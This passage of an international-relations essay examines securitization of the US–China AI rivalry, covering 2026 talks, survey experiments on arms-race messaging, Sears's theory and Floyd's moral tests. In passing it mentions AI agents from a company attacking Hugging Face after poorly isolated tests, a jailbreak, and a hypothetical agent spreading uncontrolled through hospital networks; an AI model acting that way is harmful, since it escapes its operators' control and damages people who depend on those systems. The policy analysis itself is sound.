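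The 2026 talks show that emergency rhetoric about the rivalry does not rule out cooperation on AI risk. Bessent proposed the incident alert system less than two weeks after saying that nothing would matter if China won. Alarm about AI hazards may have done more to produce the talks than any calming of the rivalry. The May discussions followed the alarm over Mythos, and the September agreement followed the attack on Hugging Face. Before the September summit, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, cited the danger of losing control of AI as the reason for Trump and Xi to sign a strong agreement. But both governments also wanted to extend their trade truce, and without the negotiators' records, nobody can say how much the alarm contributed.

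If alarm about AI's hazards contributed a lot to bringing governments to talks, that is a reason not to calm every fear at once. It doesn't refute the claim that alarm about the rival does harm, because fear of the hazards might lead governments to talk even while fear of each other makes talking difficult.

### What survey experiments have found

An experiment can test part of this claim by showing people different messages and asking what they support. The largest one on these messages is now old. In 2018, researchers surveyed 2,000 Americans for a project described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. (GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, was then at Oxford.) All participants read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The researchers then assigned them at random to read nothing more or to read one of three short articles:

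- A nationalist article quoted a National Security Council official and said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead.
- An article on the risks of an arms race quoted Elon Musk and warned of a catastrophic war.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even at the risk of a worse arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, although the write-up doesn't state what that is a percentage of. None of the articles, including the one about common humanity, changed support for cooperation much.

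Most participants did not see the two policies as alternatives. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean support for one always went with opposition to the other. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a slightly stronger correlation, −0.12, among those who had read Musk's warning. Between 12% and 14% of each group gave no opinion on military investment, so uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the result.

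Every participant read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured the effects of adding to that story but not the effect of the story itself. The Musk and Hawking articles also differed in both speaker and message, so the difference in their effects may reflect how participants felt about the two men.

Newer experiments are too small to be strong evidence. *Mikko's Shortform* reports two, with 39 and 40 American participants. In one, people considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI. In the other, they imagined being president and deciding whether to strike China after an AI breakthrough. Neither significantly changed support for international cooperation, which was already high. With about 20 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of around 0.9 standard deviations, but a single message usually has a much smaller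 effect. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a similar crisis scenario led 42 members of a LessWrong chat group to rate US–China cooperation as more likely, but people can expect cooperation without supporting it.

Ordinary polls suggest that answers depend heavily on whether the question mentions a tradeoff. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but the question mentioned no tradeoff. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* asked voters to choose in April 2026, and most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans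 opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion changed when the question supposed that another country was building them.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposed regulations, none of which mentioned a rival country. The proposals differed in their purpose, in who would write them, and in whether they were national or international. People tended to prefer safety to innovation and international rules to national ones.

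The public seems willing to support both competition and cooperation. This gives politicians more freedom to back cooperation than most of them use. Public opinion also offers only weak support for the claim that talk of an AI race makes cooperation politically harder, so that claim depends mostly on how officials and legislators behave.

### The case for keeping up the pressure

A defender of emergency measures can accept that they make cooperation harder and still think them worthwhile. China has not ruled out taking Taiwan by force. In 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained access to the networks of power, water and transport companies, apparently to disrupt them in a war. AI that finds software flaws or plans operations would help with both an invasion and such attacks, and the United States can't reliably separate civilian from military uses. If a lead in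 AI might also be decisive, waiting for proof could mean acting too late. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* criticizes this reasoning and describes how it took hold in the Biden administration. Officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and give whoever built it first lasting dominance, so they restricted China's access to chips to slow it down.

Controls may also produce cooperation later. In 1979, NATO combined its plan to station new missiles in Europe with an offer to negotiate. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived in 1983, but in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of that range. On this view, Moscow gave up its missiles because NATO had some to give up in return, and Washington should keep the chip controls until China offers something comparable. Bessent reasoned similarly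 in May when he said there would be no AI talks if China were ahead.

This is a serious argument, but leverage is useful only to a government that is willing to trade it. NATO announced from the start that it was willing to trade its missiles. Chip controls were not part of the discussion when Bessent proposed the incident system, and the bills in Congress would make them harder to trade. The controls also provide less leverage as Chinese chips improve. Much of the change in 1987 came from Gorbachev, whose reasons went well beyond the missiles.

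The stronger argument for controls is that the military threat is real, and desecuritization doesn't require anyone to deny this. Governments deal with many real dangers through budgets, licensing and treaties. The United States could keep the most important chip controls under published criteria, with notice and a right of appeal. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* recommends something close to this. It argues that in a race with no visible endpoint, the best strategy is to keep whatever advantage one can while working on shared problems.

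The case for pressure is a good reason not to give up the controls without getting something in return, but a weaker reason to treat each Chinese advance as an emergency.

### Which hazards need both governments

The United States can do a good deal about AI hazards without China's agreement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company, and American law could require that company to isolate its tests better. The government can also repair hospital software, screen orders for dangerous DNA and test models before their release.

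Cooperation matters more when a hazard crosses the border. American rules can't keep an agent built in China out of an American utility's computers or recall a Chinese model that anyone can download. In such cases, the two governments need at least a way to warn each other and a common testing standard.

Slowing a race in which both sides cut corners would require the most cooperation, because neither side can safely slow down unless it knows the other is doing the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the amount of computation used to train models and track AI chips to check compliance. If superintelligent AI is as dangerous as the paper's authors think, a much weaker agreement would not be enough. People who expect AI to develop like a normal technology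 see little reason for such a cap.

Some hazards therefore do need cooperation, but how much they need is uncertain and probably grows over time. American rules cover most of the riskiest systems while American companies are clearly ahead, but they will cover a smaller share if Chinese companies catch up.

### Sears on why fear of the rival wins

According to the dissertation abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears based his account of why states fail to act against dangers to humanity on three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI since 2014.

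His explanation begins with the absence of a world government that could declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, which leaves the decision to the great powers. Two security narratives then compete for their leaders' attention. In *humanity securitization*, the danger threatens everyone and calls for common measures. In *national securitization*, the danger is that another state will get the technology first. If the national narrative wins, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology, and the powers fail to agree. Sears thinks three conditions affect which narrative wins:

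- how stable the distribution of power among states is;
- how much power domestic groups that raise alarms have over the state, and what they want;
- what political leaders believe about the threat.

The first two cases fit this fairly well. In 1946 the United States had an atomic monopoly that everyone expected to end. It proposed an international authority but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first. By 1972 the superpowers were roughly equal, Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons program, and the two governments agreed to ban such weapons.

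A simpler explanation for the 1972 ban on biological weapons is that armies had little use for them, because they are slow and hard to control, so states gave up little by banning them. Even then, the Soviet Union secretly kept its own. If states only renounce weapons they don't much want, the ban's success is weak evidence about AI, which the US and Chinese governments both want very much.

For AI, all three of Sears's conditions currently favor the national narrative. The balance of power changes with each generation of models. Companies and security agencies with an interest in the race have good access to leaders, and Trump has called the fear of extinction a hoax.

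Other scholars doubt that better relations between the powers would be enough. Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that governments in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global dangers, coming to see them as something humanity can live with indefinitely. They find this in the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and in the climate negotiations of 1987–1992. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to explain why nuclear weapons persist. As the post *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* summarizes it, people disagreed about the danger when the weapons were new, and by the time they agreed, too much depended on the bomb. Deterrence also makes major war rarer but far worse when it comes. Each generation can reasonably hope to avoid the disaster in its own time, and so passes the risk on to the next.

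The post suggests that AI may follow the same path. Each new model brings in money and adds only a little risk, so a company or government that discounts the future will always be tempted to build one more, even if it neither hates nor fears a rival. If the post is right, a friendlier relationship between Washington and Beijing would remove one obstacle to controlling AI but leave this incentive in place, and the two governments might even become partners in developing dangerous AI.

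Whether this rules out desecuritization depends on what it takes to control the hazard. Ordinary politics can support model testing, incident reports and safety research, as governments have shown in other industries, but it has a poor record of stopping a profitable technology before a disaster. Someone who thinks superintelligence must be stopped will therefore want to ease the US–China rivalry while still treating the hazard as an emergency.

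### When an emergency might be justified

*Reconstructing desecuritisation* uses Europe's warning about its own past as the model of a *responsible securitization*. By analogy, a warning about AI would be responsible if it made governments less likely to treat each other's laboratories as military targets.

Wæver gives no general test for recognizing such cases because he believes that each political situation is unique, and that a universal rule would let people avoid responsibility for their own choices. His position is little help to a legislator deciding whether to renew an emergency power.

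Rita Floyd offers a test. In a 2011 article in the journal *Security Dialogue*, she proposed that a securitization is morally right only if it meets three conditions:

1. There is an objective existential threat, and not merely a claim of one.
2. The referent object is morally legitimate, which for Floyd means that it contributes to human well-being.
3. The response is appropriate, which requires it to match the aggressor's real capabilities and the securitizing actor to be sincere.

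Her later book, *The Morality of Security* (2019), adds further conditions, including that emergency measures must end once the threat is over. She asks whether the danger is real, a question Wæver's theory sets aside. Bourbeau and Vuori, in *Security, Resilience, and Desecuritization*, cite her for the point that desecuritization is not necessarily morally better than securitization. Their example is the women who lost out in Sierra Leone.

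Floyd's conditions give mixed results for AI. China's nuclear weapons clearly threaten the existence of the United States, but it is uncertain whether its AI does. The United States and China can both count as legitimate referent objects as countries, but the Communist Party's ideology, which Beijing feared ChatGPT would undermine, is much more doubtful. Bessent may fail the sincerity condition if he made his September remarks mainly to win over opponents of data centers.

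On the hazard, humanity easily meets the second condition, but experts disagree about whether the first is met. The June 2026 order against Anthropic probably fails the third, because it sorted users by nationality when the stated problem was a jailbreak that anyone could use. But if an uncontrolled agent were spreading through hospital networks that many lives depended on, an order to shut down the data centers running it would meet all three conditions, and the government would have to lift the order once the agent was gone.

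### Whether desecuritization is only management

Some critics make the opposite objection, that desecuritization isn't political enough. Jef Huysmans holds that the Copenhagen School's preference for it is technical, managerial and instrumental, meaning that the school recommends desecuritization because it works better and doesn't say what kind of society it should serve. Claudia Aradau likewise thinks the school pays too little attention to politics. She wants emancipation, in which people controlled by security policy gain the standing to make their own claims. In debates on sex trafficking, for example, she proposed calling the women "workers", who can demand rights, instead of "victims", who need rescue, or "migrants", who need papers.

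Hansen replies that if declaring an emergency is a deeply political act, then so is deciding to leave one. She also disputes Huysmans's reading of Wæver's claim that desecuritization would usually be more "effective". Huysmans took "effective" to be a manager's word, but Hansen argues that one can also be effective in pursuing a moral aim, and that the Danish *effektiv* can suggest something that enables people to act. Her best evidence is that Wæver developed the idea to give Eastern European dissidents more room, and described himself at the time as a peace activist.

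This is a good defense of Wæver and the theory, but it doesn't show that a particular case of desecuritization is political in Aradau's sense. When finance officials discuss AI incidents behind closed doors, they may well make war less likely, but the people harmed by those incidents have no part in the discussion. One way to meet Aradau's objection would be to let a hospital whose systems an AI agent had damaged claim compensation from the company responsible, in either country's courts. The hospital would then take part as a claimant, rather than having its losses discussed only by officials.

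### Comparing the four forms

A good form of desecuritization should therefore reduce enmity, open the issue to public debate and leave governments able to act on the hazard. The table rates each form on these three criteria for US–China relations over AI. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections, and no published study contains them.

| Form | Less enmity | More public debate | Capacity to act on the hazard |
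|---|---|---|---|
| Change through stabilization | Some, while mutual recognition lasts | Little, since officials run the talks | Good for accidents and testing, poor for slowing development |
| Replacement by a shared danger | Some between the two countries, perhaps more toward others | Depends on the danger | Good for the shared danger, weaker for the rest |
| Rearticulation | Most, on the disputes it settles | Most | Potentially the best, if both sides accept limits |
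| Silencing | Little | None | Survives only while funding does |

Rearticulation is the best form in theory but the hardest to achieve. Silencing is the worst, although a strategic time-out might protect some technical work for a while. Change through stabilization is the only form with much evidence in current US–China relations. It supports the third premise, that some form can make cooperation easier without ending work on the hazard, but only for fairly undemanding work.

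The criteria can also conflict. More public debate should in principle make China policy less of an emergency, but debate in Congress has mostly pushed toward stricter controls, so a negotiator might reasonably conclude that Congress should hear as little as possible. The polls give some reason to doubt this, since voters who have to weigh the lead against safety often choose safety. A debate that included the downsides of racing could go differently from a hearing only about who is ahead.

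### Stabilization first, rearticulation later

The most promising form is also the hardest, so one natural plan is to begin with stabilization. Regular meetings and an incident channel would give each side a record of how the other behaves. Technical staff could develop ways to check what a data center is doing, which a settlement with verified mutual limits would need. The governments could then settle one complaint at a time, perhaps starting with covert copying.

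Relations between China and the Soviet Union followed roughly this course. In the 1960s Mao presented Soviet "revisionism" as a threat to the Chinese Communist Party's survival, and in 1969 the two armies fought on their border. According to Bourbeau and Vuori, relations began to mend in the early 1980s, but rearticulation came only after the fall of the Soviet Union. China and Russia formed a strategic partnership in 1996 and settled the rest of their border in the following years.

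The example shows that bitter rivals can move from easing tensions to a settlement. But it took decades, and one of the two states collapsed during that time. China and Russia also came to see terrorism, separatism and religious extremism as shared threats, so replacement may have contributed. AI could change a great deal before such a slow process led to a settlement.

Stabilization could also make a settlement less likely, because once the talks have reduced the risk of an accidental crisis, both governments may feel less need to tackle the harder disputes. If the talks are held regularly until Trump's term ends in January 2029 and the two governments have still not discussed chip licensing or any limit on dangerous development, that will be strong evidence against the idea that stabilization leads to rearticulation. Cancellation of the talks would count against the plan even earlier, especially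 if Beijing canceled them over something unrelated to AI, such as an arms sale to Taiwan.

### Calming the rivalry while the hazard stays urgent

The other combination would desecuritize the rivalry but keep the hazard securitized. This fits Sears's diagnosis best, since it weakens the national narrative and keeps the one about humanity. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) develops Sears's ideas for nuclear weapons and likewise calls for restoring relations among the great powers and moving toward common security. The Biological Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent in one respect, because the superpowers were easing their rivalry while treating a whole class of weapons as intolerable. They signed it in April 1972, weeks before the SALT agreements.

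It is hard to keep the threat from AI separate from the threat from a rival country. The most drastic American measure against an AI hazard so far excluded foreigners, and a government that keeps emergency powers against dangerous AI may come to see the rival's AI as especially dangerous. Aviation is a mixed example. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months, China's regulator grounded the model first, in March 2019, and the American regulator followed two days later. Grounding a plane worldwide is drastic, but both regulators had ordinary legal powers to do it, and neither country had to call the other an enemy. Yet Chinese airlines resumed flying the model only in 2023, about two years after American ones, and many observers suspected that trade tensions were part of the reason.

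This suggests treating the hazard as urgent without a permanent emergency. A legislature could decide in advance, in public, when the government may shut down an AI system, on what evidence and for how long. The law could apply the same test to domestic and foreign systems and require the government to publish its reasons once the danger had passed. Most work on the hazard would then be politicized, and the emergency powers would resemble the power to ground a plane. Bourbeau and Vuori call attention to desecuritizing moves made before an issue has become a security matter. Such a law could be one of these moves, because governments have mostly handled the AI hazard through ordinary policy.

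The next serious incident will test whether governments can treat the hazard separately from the rivalry. Suppose an American company's AI agent causes real damage in both countries. If Washington restricts that company and shares what it learned with Beijing, the governments will have kept the two issues separate. If Washington instead puts new limits on Chinese access to chips or models, or if Beijing treats the damage as an attack even after Washington has explained it, then securitizing the hazard will have worsened the rivalry, when it was meant to continue after the rivalry had ended.
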